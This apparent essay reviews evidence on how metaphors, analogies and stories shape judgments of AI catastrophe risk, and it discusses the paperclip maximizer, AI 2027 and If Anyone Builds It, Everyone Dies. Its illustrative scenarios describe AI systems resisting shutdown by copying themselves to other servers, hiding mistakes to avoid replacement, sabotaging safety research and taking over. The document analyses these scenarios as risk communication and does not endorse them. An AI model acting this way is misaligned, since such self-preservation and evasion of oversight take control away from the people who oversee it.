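Meta-analyses are a better guide than this one dispute, and they find small effects. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's 2002 review, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found an average correlation of .07 between reading a metaphor instead of literal language and agreeing with the message. With a correlation that small, a person who read the metaphor would agree more than one who read the literal version about 54% of the time. Experiments from 2001 to 2015 give an average correlation of .09, which raises that figure to about 55%.

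Across 91 experiments with 34,783 people in total, metaphors in political messages had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (about 53%). The effect was 0.22 when a comparison organized the whole message, but only 0.04, close to nothing, when the metaphor changed just a few words. A news report can be organized this way without using a word like "race", for example by treating an election as a contest and covering who is ahead instead of what the candidates propose. Calling AI "a beast" in passing would therefore probably do little, while an article that treats AI development throughout as a race between countries might do more. These averages may be too high, because experiments in journals found larger effects than those in dissertations and conference papers (0.13 against 0.05), although that difference could be due to chance.

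Sopory and Dillard found a much higher correlation of .42 under the best conditions, when a message used a single new metaphor early on and the subject was familiar. A comparison for AI catastrophe can easily be new, used alone and placed early, but most people are unfamiliar with the subject.

A metaphor's effect can also depend on the audience's interests. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students heard strong or weak arguments for making everyone write a senior thesis. When the message contained a sports metaphor, only students who liked sports found the strong arguments more persuasive than the weak ones. A chess analogy might likewise make an argument about AI easier for chess players to follow and harder for other people. Flusberg and colleagues, who include Thibodeau, also write that dramatic effects from very subtle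 changes in wording seem especially hard to replicate, and that nobody knows how long most such effects last.

Experiments may miss some of the influence that metaphors have in politics. In *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), Amber Boeynaems and colleagues reviewed 109 studies and found that the metaphors studied in real political texts are typically more negative and extreme than those tested in experiments. People also hear the same metaphor for years, while an experiment usually presents it once.

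Still, the evidence is far weaker than some writing on AI suggests. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), an article about metaphors for generative AI, cites the 2011 crime experiments for the "enormous, often unnoticed, power" of metaphors. "Enormous" doesn't fit the later experiments or the meta-analyses. "Often unnoticed" is fair, because in experiments from 2013, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

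Researchers have done little to test AI metaphors directly. The closest experiments test human-like wording. Hou and colleagues (2026) found that it made no clear difference, and they cite two earlier studies, from 2024 and 2025, that also found no overall effect on how people judged AI products. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public to measure what people already thought, and someone who calls AI a thief may have picked the word to match that opinion.

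Researchers could tell some people that advanced AI is like a chess champion and others that it is like a nuclear weapon, then ask both groups how likely a catastrophe is. If the effect were as large as the average for political messages, they would need about 1,300 people in each group to detect it reliably. They should also ask separately how likely a superhuman system is to exist, to oppose us and to win, since a chess analogy should change only the last answer.

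### Carrying an idea from one case to another

An analogy can also fail because people don't think of it when they need it. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a patient with a stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy healthy tissue, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only about one student in ten thinks of this without help.

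Some students had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he sent small groups along several roads and had them arrive together. When Gick and Holyoak told students that the story might help, about three quarters solved the tumor problem. Without that hint, most students did not use the story they had just read.

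In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had students compare two stories with the same solution, one about an army and one about firefighters. These students were about twice as likely to solve the tumor problem without a hint as students who read only one story. Those who could explain what the stories had in common did best.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, writes that this line of research found that people often fail to think of a relevant case they remember well, and that the cases they do think of tend to share surface features with the new one. She adds that these claims were later disputed.

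If the claims are right, a single memorable image of AI risk will tend to come to mind at the wrong times. Someone who pictures a robot soldier will probably think of it when a company shows off a walking robot. They may not think of it when a freight company lets its scheduling software rent more servers, although that is a much bigger step toward what happens in the Rotterdam story. Similarly, someone may recall a chess analogy whenever AI wins a game but not when AI starts negotiating contracts.

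Asking people what two analogies have in common should help them see the general idea. A chess champion and the other side's lawyer share little except that each is highly skilled and wants something you don't. Anyone who notices this can apply it to software that resembles neither. But Gick and Holyoak's students worked on a puzzle a few minutes after reading a story, and nobody seems to have tested whether comparing two analogies helps people recognize a dangerous AI system months later.

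### What different comparisons suggest doing about AI

A comparison can also affect what people want to do about a danger, whatever probability they give it. In LawAI's *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, the researcher Matthijs Maas lists 55 comparisons for AI and the policy questions each one brings up. By late 2025 other researchers had published several more lists of this kind, which *AI metaphor studies* (2025) surveys. Some of Maas's examples are:

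| AI as | What policymakers are likely to think about |
| --- | --- |
| An ordinary IT product | Existing rules on product safety and government purchasing |
| A "stochastic parrot" that only imitates understanding | Bias and the limits of what AI can do |
| An alien | Deception and behavior nobody can understand |
| A weapon of mass destruction | Who can get hold of it, and the risk of terrorist attacks |
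| The new electricity | Effects across industries, and inequality |
| A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between countries |

Comparing AI to a product is reasonable, but it leaves out a lot. Product safety rules suit a toaster, which can't hurt anyone until somebody plugs it in. Maas notes that this approach misses risks that arise while a company is still developing an AI system. If a system could copy itself to other servers during testing, a safety check before sale would come too late. Comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction would direct attention to who has it, but would leave out the danger in the Rotterdam story, because a weapon has no goals of its own.

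In court, the choice of comparison can determine who is liable. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders replied that the programs are more like an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none. A US law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If courts treat a chatbot like a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection, but if they treat the chatbot as an author, the maker may be liable for its false statements.

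These disputes show that comparisons matter as arguments, but not that they cause policies. Maas reports, for example, that the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and that this helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. The word may have given officials the idea, but officials who already wanted a larger role in computer security would also have had reason to prefer it.

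Maas also gives an example that counts against relying on vividness. Graphic descriptions of the injuries apparently helped campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but similar efforts to draw attention to "killer robots" were less successful. One possible reason is that campaigners against mines could point to people whom mines had maimed.

Maas suggests asking what a comparison draws attention to, what it hides and which others were possible, rather than looking for the one correct metaphor for AI. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 crime experiments offer some support for this. People who were asked to compare the beast and virus metaphors directly could work out which policies each one favored. Readers who see only one metaphor don't have that contrast to help them.

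Using several comparisons may make a message less persuasive, since Sopory and Dillard found the largest effects for a single metaphor. That is acceptable if the aim is to help readers judge the risk for themselves, but the comparisons have to differ in what they assume. A chess champion, an invading army and a hostile alien all assume an enemy, so they are not three independent reasons to worry. A writer could replace two of them with a lawyer who works for you and a factory that poisons a river because nobody considered the damage. Readers would then have to ask whether an AI system would oppose us, serve us or harm us without any conflict.

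## Whether concrete examples help people understand and remember an abstract point

An example that slightly distorts people's estimates of AI risk may still be worth using if, without it, they couldn't follow the argument or would forget it within a week. Teachers face the same choice whenever they explain something abstract, so most of the evidence on whether examples help comes from classrooms and from experiments on reading.

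*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 comparisons between stories and texts that explain a subject, such as essays and textbook passages. On average, people remembered and understood stories better, by 0.55 standard deviations. At that difference, a random person who read a story would outscore a random person who read an expository text about 65% of the time. The advantage was 0.72 standard deviations for memory, 0.48 for comprehension, and 0.44 among adults.

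Mar and colleagues give several reasons why stories should be easier to understand and remember than essays. Events in a story cause one another in order, as in everyday life. The plot is about what a character wants and what is in the way, and readers know enough about people to fill in what the author leaves out. Essays tend to use unfamiliar words and too few connecting words such as "because".

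The argument about AI is unusually easy to tell as a story because it already describes a sequence of events. A system has a goal, people might switch it off, and it acts to stop them. In the Rotterdam story, the order to cut delays, the planned shutdown and the escape match these steps and follow one another for the same reasons. Someone who can retell the story and explain why each event happened has understood most of the argument.

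But readers can also fill in the wrong details. Mar and colleagues give an example of an easy inference, that a character will feel hurt if friends don't invite them to a party. Someone who makes the same kind of inference about the system in the Rotterdam story may suppose that it fears being switched off or resents the engineers, although the argument requires neither. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned that imagining a superintelligence as human-like leads to many misconceptions.

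Only four of the 37 articles tested people after a delay. In those four, the average advantage for stories was 0.53, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.31 to 1.36, so it is unclear whether people still remember stories better weeks later.

Most of the experiments also didn't try to match the content of the story and the essay. In the eight studies that did, the average effect was 0.57, but the interval again included zero. In *Learning and memory of factual content from narrative and expository text*, Wolfe and Mienko taught 90 undergraduates about the circulatory system using either a story or an expository text. Mar and colleagues list average memory scores of 34% for the story and 30% or 31% for the expository text, and comprehension scores of 17% for the story and 18% or 20% for the expository text. The story may have helped so little because its plot had no bearing on how blood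 circulates.

Journals also appear more likely to publish experiments in which people remember stories better than expository text. Mar and colleagues obtained two unpublished studies, and in all six comparisons from those studies, readers of the expository text scored 2 to 8 percentage points higher. The same researcher worked on both studies, so including them corrects only slightly for this possible bias.

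### Interesting details that get in the way

Education researchers call interesting but irrelevant additions "seductive details", such as a fun fact about a volcano in a lesson about tectonic plates. In a 1989 experiment by Ruth Garner and colleagues, 93% of people who read a passage without such details could list all of its main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read it with them. Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, note that the details made the passage nearly 40% longer, so the people who read them also had more to remember.

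The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. If they think about the volcano, or try to work out how it relates to the lesson, they have less attention left for the plates.

In 2020 Sundararajan and Adesope combined 68 results from 7,521 people on seductive details, which are interesting but irrelevant to the point being taught. The details reduced learning by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, according to ACU's *Seductive details*, a summary for teachers from Australian Catholic University. A person who learned without the details would therefore do better than a person who learned with them about 59% of the time. The harm was 0.41 standard deviations in studies that measured both memory and transfer, which is the ability to apply what one has learned to a new problem. Six results from studies that measured only transfer showed a benefit instead,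 but they were not statistically significant.

According to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020), interesting but irrelevant details harmed learning more on paper than on a screen. The harm was also greater when people couldn't control the pace of the lesson, when the detail stayed in view, or when it appeared next to a useful diagram. A picture of a killer robot printed in a magazine beside a diagram of how AI systems learn their goals would meet all of these conditions except the one about pace.

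Other reviews are less discouraging. Of the 39 studies in Günter Daniel Rey's 2012 review, 11 found the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not find it. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 177 results from 50 studies, puts the average harm at only 0.16. Sundararajan called the effect "fairly small" in an email quoted in Learning and the Brain's *Seductive details*, and advised teachers not to feel too guilty about the occasional joke.

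Tislar and Steelman tried to improve on the early experiments. They gave 132 students a lesson on plate tectonics and matched the added details for length and reading level. The interesting details reduced recall only among students who had also received a list of learning objectives, the opposite of what they expected. But each of the six groups had about 22 students, so the pattern may be due to chance.

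Writers can probably reduce the harm without removing the details. In a 2019 experiment by Alexander Eitel and colleagues, seductive details hurt performance only if nobody had told the students that the details were irrelevant. Wang found in *An Investigation of the Seductive Details Effect* that students overcame the harm when they explained the material to themselves in a focused way. A writer telling the Rotterdam story could add that the ships don't matter and ask readers to explain why a system that ran a hospital might also resist a shutdown.

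### Starting with an example or with the rule

Concrete detail might also make it harder to apply an idea in a new setting. In 2008, Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler tested this with a small mathematical system, in which rules determine the result of combining any two of its three elements. Some college students learned the rules from abstract symbols. Others learned them from concrete examples such as measuring cups, where the answer is the amount left over after filling a whole cup. For instance, two cups that are each two-thirds full make one full cup with a third left over, so the answer is one-third.

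The students then had to apply the rules to an unfamiliar game. Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) reports that those who had learned from concrete examples couldn't do it, while those who had learned from symbols were much more likely to succeed. The British Psychological Society reported that learning from symbols alone also worked better than learning from a mixture of the two.

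Jones (2009), in *Transfer, Abstraction, and Context*, objected that the two kinds of example differed in their mathematics as well as in how abstract they were. Students can reason about amounts of liquid when the example uses cups, but that doesn't help them in a game without amounts. Jones also noted that the final task was similar to the training and that the researchers prompted students to use what they had learned. Outside a laboratory, people usually have to notice for themselves that an old idea applies, and many of the students who read about the general and the fortress did not.

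*The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (2020), a later replication, gives a stronger reason to doubt the 2008 result. In it, people who trained with improved concrete examples did at least as well as people who trained with abstract ones. The 2008 result is therefore better evidence against the concrete examples used in that study than against concrete examples in general.

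Teachers can combine concrete and abstract material through concreteness fading, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Jerome Bruner. They start with a concrete case and remove its particulars step by step until only the principle is left. Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues recommended this order in a 2014 research review, *Concreteness fading in mathematics and science instruction*. Fyfe, McNeil and Borjas then tested it with children in 2015. According to Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning*, children who went from concrete to abstract materials did well on both the early practice problems and transfer. Those who saw only concrete materials had the lowest transfer scores, and those who saw only abstract materials did worse on the practice problems.

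The Rotterdam story could fade like this:

1. The freight system learns that engineers will shut it down, and it copies itself to other servers because it can't cut delays once it is off.
2. An AI system with some task learns that people plan to replace it, and it prevents this because it could not finish the task otherwise.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes, so a capable system may resist correction whatever its goal is.

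A reader who skips from the first step to the third has to work out alone which parts of the story to drop. I expect many would drop the wrong ones, but this is a guess based on research on mathematics lessons. *One Instructional Sequence Fits all?* (2021) examines whether the method suits even physics, chemistry and biology, and adults reading an article about AI differ more from children learning arithmetic than students of those sciences do.

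### The paperclip example line by line

Much of this evidence fits together if we separate details that an argument depends on from details that only decorate it. We can tell which kind a detail is by replacing it and checking whether the conclusion still follows. A good example consists of the argument's steps, while seductive details are decorative by definition. This distinction doesn't explain everything, since many experiments found that decorative details did no harm.

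A story's plot can also depend on a detail that doesn't matter to its argument. The engineers in Rotterdam need a reason to schedule a shutdown, so the story would make no sense without the forged inspections or something like them. But the argument would be the same if the company were shutting the system down to save electricity.

The best-known example in writing on AI risk is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The left column of this table gives a short version, similar to how people often tell it.

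| The example | Essential to the argument | Replaceable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owners of a paperclip factory build an AI system far more intelligent than any person. | The system is far more capable than people. | The factory and its owners |
| Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. | The goal has no limit and leaves out everything people care about. | Paperclips |
| It does not hate anyone. | It can do harm without malice. | Nothing |
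| It foresees that people may switch it off or change its goal, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it stops them. | Interference would make the goal harder to reach. | The way it stops them |
| It turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. | It uses up things that people need to live. | What it builds |

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* includes Yudkowsky's list of the ideas the example illustrates, which is close to the middle column. In his list, the system would not change its own goal, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. It would seek matter, energy and scientific knowledge. It would neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else.

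Other writers have made the same argument with examples other than paperclips. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* mentions a system that turns all available matter into computers to solve a mathematical problem, and another that measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

Because paperclips are so trivial, they help illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an extremely intelligent system could pursue a goal people find almost worthless. Thumbtacks would work equally well, but a cure for cancer would not, because people value it. According to Alignment Forum, paperclips were also a suitable example because they arouse little emotion and nobody is likely to build a system that pursues them.

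A reader may decide that nobody would be foolish enough to build a paperclip maximizer, and so dismiss the argument it illustrates. Poor examples lowered people's estimates in some of the experiments on unpacking, and the paperclip example could likewise lower estimates of AI risk.

### Remembering the paperclips but not the point

In the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, the factory has probably caused more confusion than the paperclips. In many retellings, somebody asks an AI system for paperclips and it obeys too literally. In a typical version from the LessWrong post *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a man named John asks a system named Mary to get as many paperclips as it can. Mary empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips and kills everyone with a biological weapon so that nobody can switch it off. The post criticizes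 this story for making Mary sound like an evil genie, who might have done what John wanted if he had chosen his words more carefully.

AI researchers call this outer misalignment, meaning that people give a system the wrong goal. In inner misalignment, people try to give it the right goal, but it ends up with a different one. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky meant the example to illustrate inner misalignment, but many people took it to be about a system told to make paperclips. The difference matters because more careful instructions might have stopped Mary, but they would not help with a system that doesn't have the goal its makers tried to give it.

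It is hard to tell how much of the misunderstanding of the paperclip example comes from faulty memory, because some of the people who supposedly missed the point may have remembered Bostrom's version correctly. In a March 2003 mailing list post, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing an AI that makes endless paperclips. Bostrom gave more detail in a paper later that year, blaming "a well-meaning team of programmers" who make a big mistake in designing the system's goals. Nobody in the paper owns a paperclip factory or orders any paperclips, but a mistake in designing the goals sounds more like outer misalignment than inner.

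Still, someone could remember the example and forget the argument. Every version contains the word "paperclip", so remembering it doesn't help anyone tell the versions apart, and a factory that takes orders is a natural detail to add. Tislar, Lehman and Steelman (2020), in *The Seductive Detail Effect in Popular Youtube Instructional Videos*, found something similar with a video that contained 36 seductive details. Its viewers were less likely than people who saw an edited version without those details to report ideas related to the purpose of the lesson, and more likely to report ideas that were not in the video.

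To find out whether this happens with AI risk, researchers could give one group the abstract argument alone, another the argument with the paperclip example, and a third the argument with an example that fades into the principle. A few weeks later, they could ask all three groups why a system might resist being switched off. People who understood the argument should answer that the system couldn't reach its goal if it were off, not that it wanted to live. Asking those who had read an example what the system was making would test only whether they remembered the example.

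People could then read about two new cases, with no hint that they relate to the earlier reading. In one, a robot in a paperclip factory crushes a worker's hand because a sensor has failed. In the other, an AI system that schedules operations at a hospital hides its mistakes so that the staff won't replace it before it reaches its target. The researchers would then ask which case is more like the danger in the argument. Suppose 90% of those who read the paperclip example remember the paperclips, but only 60% choose the hospital, the same share as in the group that read the argument alone. The example would have been memorable without helping people apply the argument.

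Finally, everyone could estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by pursuing a trivial manufacturing goal, the chance that it causes one by pursuing any other unintended goal, and the total risk. Someone who understood the example might put the first at one in a million and the second at 5%. If the example raises only the manufacturing estimate, people have mistaken the illustration for a prediction.

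Researchers have used one of these three measures, probability, to study AI risk, but not in the form needed here. The Harvard survey covered the total risk, and Hoes and Gilardi asked about catastrophes and present harms, but neither study compared the route in an example with other routes to the same catastrophe. The reported results of these two studies, the Doomsday packet experiment and Field's experiment with four texts include no test of whether people could explain the argument or apply it to a new case.

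## Published AI catastrophe scenarios and the disputes about them

Most people who have read a detailed story about an AI catastrophe read one of a few published scenarios, or a news article about one, rather than a story in an experiment. We can't tell how much these scenarios changed readers' beliefs, because nobody knows what the readers would have thought without them. But some of the writers have explained why they told a story and how much of it they believed, and the arguments that followed show how other people interpreted it.

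### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best known of these stories and runs month by month from the middle of 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In the story, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and China steals one of its models. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, so it has goals its makers didn't intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and somebody leaks their memo about it to *The New York Times*.

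A committee of officials and company leaders then decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and governments and companies let that successor make more and more decisions. In 2030, the AI in charge kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and people stay in control, though the authors think this took some luck.

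AI Futures Project says on its *AI 2027* website that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, coauthor Eli Lifland gave another reason for writing a scenario, saying that it feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. That helps if readers were underrating the risk, but a scenario can feel real even if it is unlikely.

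Kokotajlo, Lifland and two others decided what would happen in AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks Alexander was probably a very large part of the scenario's success. Giving some readers a draft from before the rewrite and others the published version would have been a good test of how vividness affects judgments of risk, because the events in both would have been much the same.

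### How likely its authors thought it was

Lifland said that the team tried to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the big questions, such as when AI would overtake people and whether it would have the wrong goals, they mostly chose the answer they considered most likely. On smaller questions, they forced themselves to pick an answer. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story. He also put the chance that an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone at less than 50%, and said that many of his coauthors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. So several of them doubted that the biological attack would happen even if everything before it came true.

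A story made up of the most likely event for each month would have been far too calm to be realistic. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any one month is that it doesn't, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, but he knew that critics would call any particular surprise unlikely, and they would be right. So improbable details aren't evidence that a scenario's author did a bad job.

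The authors trusted the earlier parts of the story much more than the later ones. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, April 2027 is the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Agent-4 doesn't exist by then, so everything about losing control comes later. The team has run more than 30 role-playing exercises that start from April 2027. In some, the AI followed human intentions, in others it didn't, and a few escalated to a world war.

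One reason AI 2027 has two endings is that a single ending might have overstated its authors' confidence. This was a sensible precaution, since experiments have found that explaining a second plausible outcome makes people less attached to the first. But the endings share all the events up to October 2027 and both lead to superintelligence soon afterward, so readers see an alternative to extinction but not to very fast progress. The project offered $2,500 for good rival scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few exciting ones people wrote.

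### The argument about the curves

The most detailed criticism was about the forecasts published with the story. One of them used the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all the doublings together is

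4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

Under this curve, AI's time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it is at the start. The blogger titotal, a physicist, thought there was very little evidence for the curve and showed that other curves fit the past data about as well but lead to very different dates.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. They defended theirs by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon. They now thought they should have given curves like it more weight than the original 45%. They also admitted several errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting the model moved Lifland's median date for an AI that can do any coding job at a leading company from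 August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters rejected titotal's broader complaint that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this. Someone considering law school, for example, has to make some guess about AI, even if it is that nothing will change. The forecasters also compared their scenario to the war games in which armies rehearse a conflict over Taiwan. *The practical value of flawed models* adds in their defense that being unprepared for early AI could do more harm than preparing too soon.

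The war games are a good argument for writing scenarios, but a weaker one for publishing a single scenario with a year in its title. Armies can play the same conflict many times with different results, while most readers of *AI 2027* will have read only one story. The forecasts titotal examined are about when AI will be able to automate coding. They don't help anyone judge whether Agent-4 would turn against its makers, though readers may trust that part of the story more because it has graphs beside it. Rejecting the whole scenario because of errors in the forecasts is the opposite mistake, since a later date doesn't make the outcome safer.

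### Whether 2027 was the prediction

When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, which they define roughly as AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. A forecaster can think this and still expect AGI to arrive later. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 50% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median is the end of 2029.

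AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland held over the years:

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

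Kokotajlo's median had thus moved past 2027 before the story came out. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few such changes. Changing a date in a story means revising every later event that depends on it, which takes much longer than updating a number in a forecast.

Some journalists treated 2027 as a firm prediction. In the week the scenario appeared, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it detailed and fictional. But the following January, an *Inc.* headline said that an AI expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline, although people in the scenario die in 2030. The AI Futures Project complained that several articles compared the year it had originally considered most likely with its new medians. That comparison makes the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast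 look about a year longer than it was. The project had already added a note to its website in November 2025 explaining what 2027 meant. Lifland said the title had made more people focus on the date than the team expected. A title with a year in it encourages readers to treat that year as a firm prediction, but these examples don't show how many ordinary readers did so.

The forecast dates first moved later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late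 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again in August.

The big change came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In the second half of their headline, they wrote that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all", which may confuse readers who thought 2027 had always been the prediction.

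Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the speedup from AI would be about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the story. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that METR labeled the 80% a guess and removed some of the evidence for it from the public version. Other reasonable assumptions put the overall increase between 1.1 and 2.9 times, which with the same 80% would make the speedup from AI about 1.1 to 2.5.

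Even if METR is right, the news supports only the story's claims about speed. Suppose that in 2025 a reader gave progress this fast a 20% chance and, if it happened, gave the rest of the "race" ending a 5% chance of following, for a total of 1%. If fast progress now looks 80% likely, the total rises to 4%. The reader should change the 5% only after also learning something about whether people can control such systems.

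### A story its authors don't call a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, five months after *AI 2027*. The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI system built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable hides its plans, copies itself outside the company, and gets money and help from people who don't know what they are working for. It later releases an engineered virus that causes cancer, and people give Sable more and more computing power in the hope that it will find a cure. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

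Yudkowsky and Soares say that real events would differ from their scenario, but they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route. They compare this to an ice cube in hot water, which everyone knows will melt even though nobody can say where each molecule will go.

That kind of prediction can be sound. An engineer who finds that a bridge is carrying twice the load it can bear can predict a collapse without knowing which bolt will break first, and proof that one particular bolt is strong wouldn't refute the prediction. But the engineer has measured the load, and we can predict that ice will melt because we have a well-tested theory and have watched it happen countless times. Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable support for their prediction about AI. They try to supply it in the first part of the book, where they argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of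 designing them, so nobody can choose the goals that result, and that a superhuman system with other goals would defeat us. The story can't support either claim, because Yudkowsky and Soares decided what Sable wants and how well its plans work.

Objections to the story also differ in how much they matter. If a biologist shows that Sable's virus wouldn't spread, that rules out one route to catastrophe but hardly changes the total risk. An objection to the same detail matters more if it also counts against a premise that other routes share. For example, if nobody, however intelligent, can develop any new weapon without years of slow laboratory tests, many other routes become slower too.

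Reviewers disagreed about whether the storytelling helped. Tom Whipple of *The Times* in London thought the book told its stories well and compared parts of it to a thriller. Alexander, who had made *AI 2027* more engaging, reviewed the book on his blog and found the Sable story needlessly dramatic, partly because it depends on a sudden technical leap. He wasn't sure whether the writing was at fault or the authors expect AI to develop differently than he does. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected to the expectation of a sudden leap. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems first, and she thought the book did too little to rule this out. Her criticism is the most important of these because it would apply even if the book had no story.

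None of the reviewers could know how the story affected other readers, and people tend to overestimate how much vivid writing persuades others. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk covered the whole argument, so it didn't isolate the story's effect.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

Other critics think detailed stories make the risk harder to believe. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), a blog post written the day after the November update, Alex Wennerberg describes asking about extinction activists at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx and hearing the audience laugh. Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the power of AI companies' products. Jacob Aron, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *New Scientist*, found it very readable but thought its argument failed, and preferred that people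 work on existing problems such as climate change.

The resemblance to science fiction is a weak reason to think the risk is low. Novelists would write about murderous machines whether or not real ones were going to be dangerous, so such novels are hardly evidence either way. But readers may well find a scenario less believable because it resembles science fiction. Some people who co-wrote stories about a satellite attack complained that the stories were implausible, although average support for satellite security still rose.

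*AI 2027* says a superintelligent AI might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, but leaves this out of its story because such claims "naturally engender skepticism". The AI in the story is better at lobbying than any person, though the paper says the plot would still make sense if it were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. The story is therefore less dramatic in this respect than what the paper considers possible, and a reader who discounts it for being dramatic may be correcting for something already removed. The story does include biological weapons and robots that scan the victims' brains, in the passage Wennerberg quotes.

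Wennerberg attributes the disbelief more to tone than to detail. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in a long and careful post that there was maybe a 20% chance of AI ending normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or the damage along the way. Wennerberg says most people who believed this would be distraught, so calm experts seem insincere, and protesters who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI are easier to believe. Calmness is poor evidence of insincerity, since doctors deliver terrible news calmly every day. But if Wennerberg is right about how people react, leaving the robots out of a scenario won't make it much more convincing.

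### The coverage after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His warning drew more attention than any other that year, although it contained no story. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) reports that every major publication then covered the question, and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies called for slower development.

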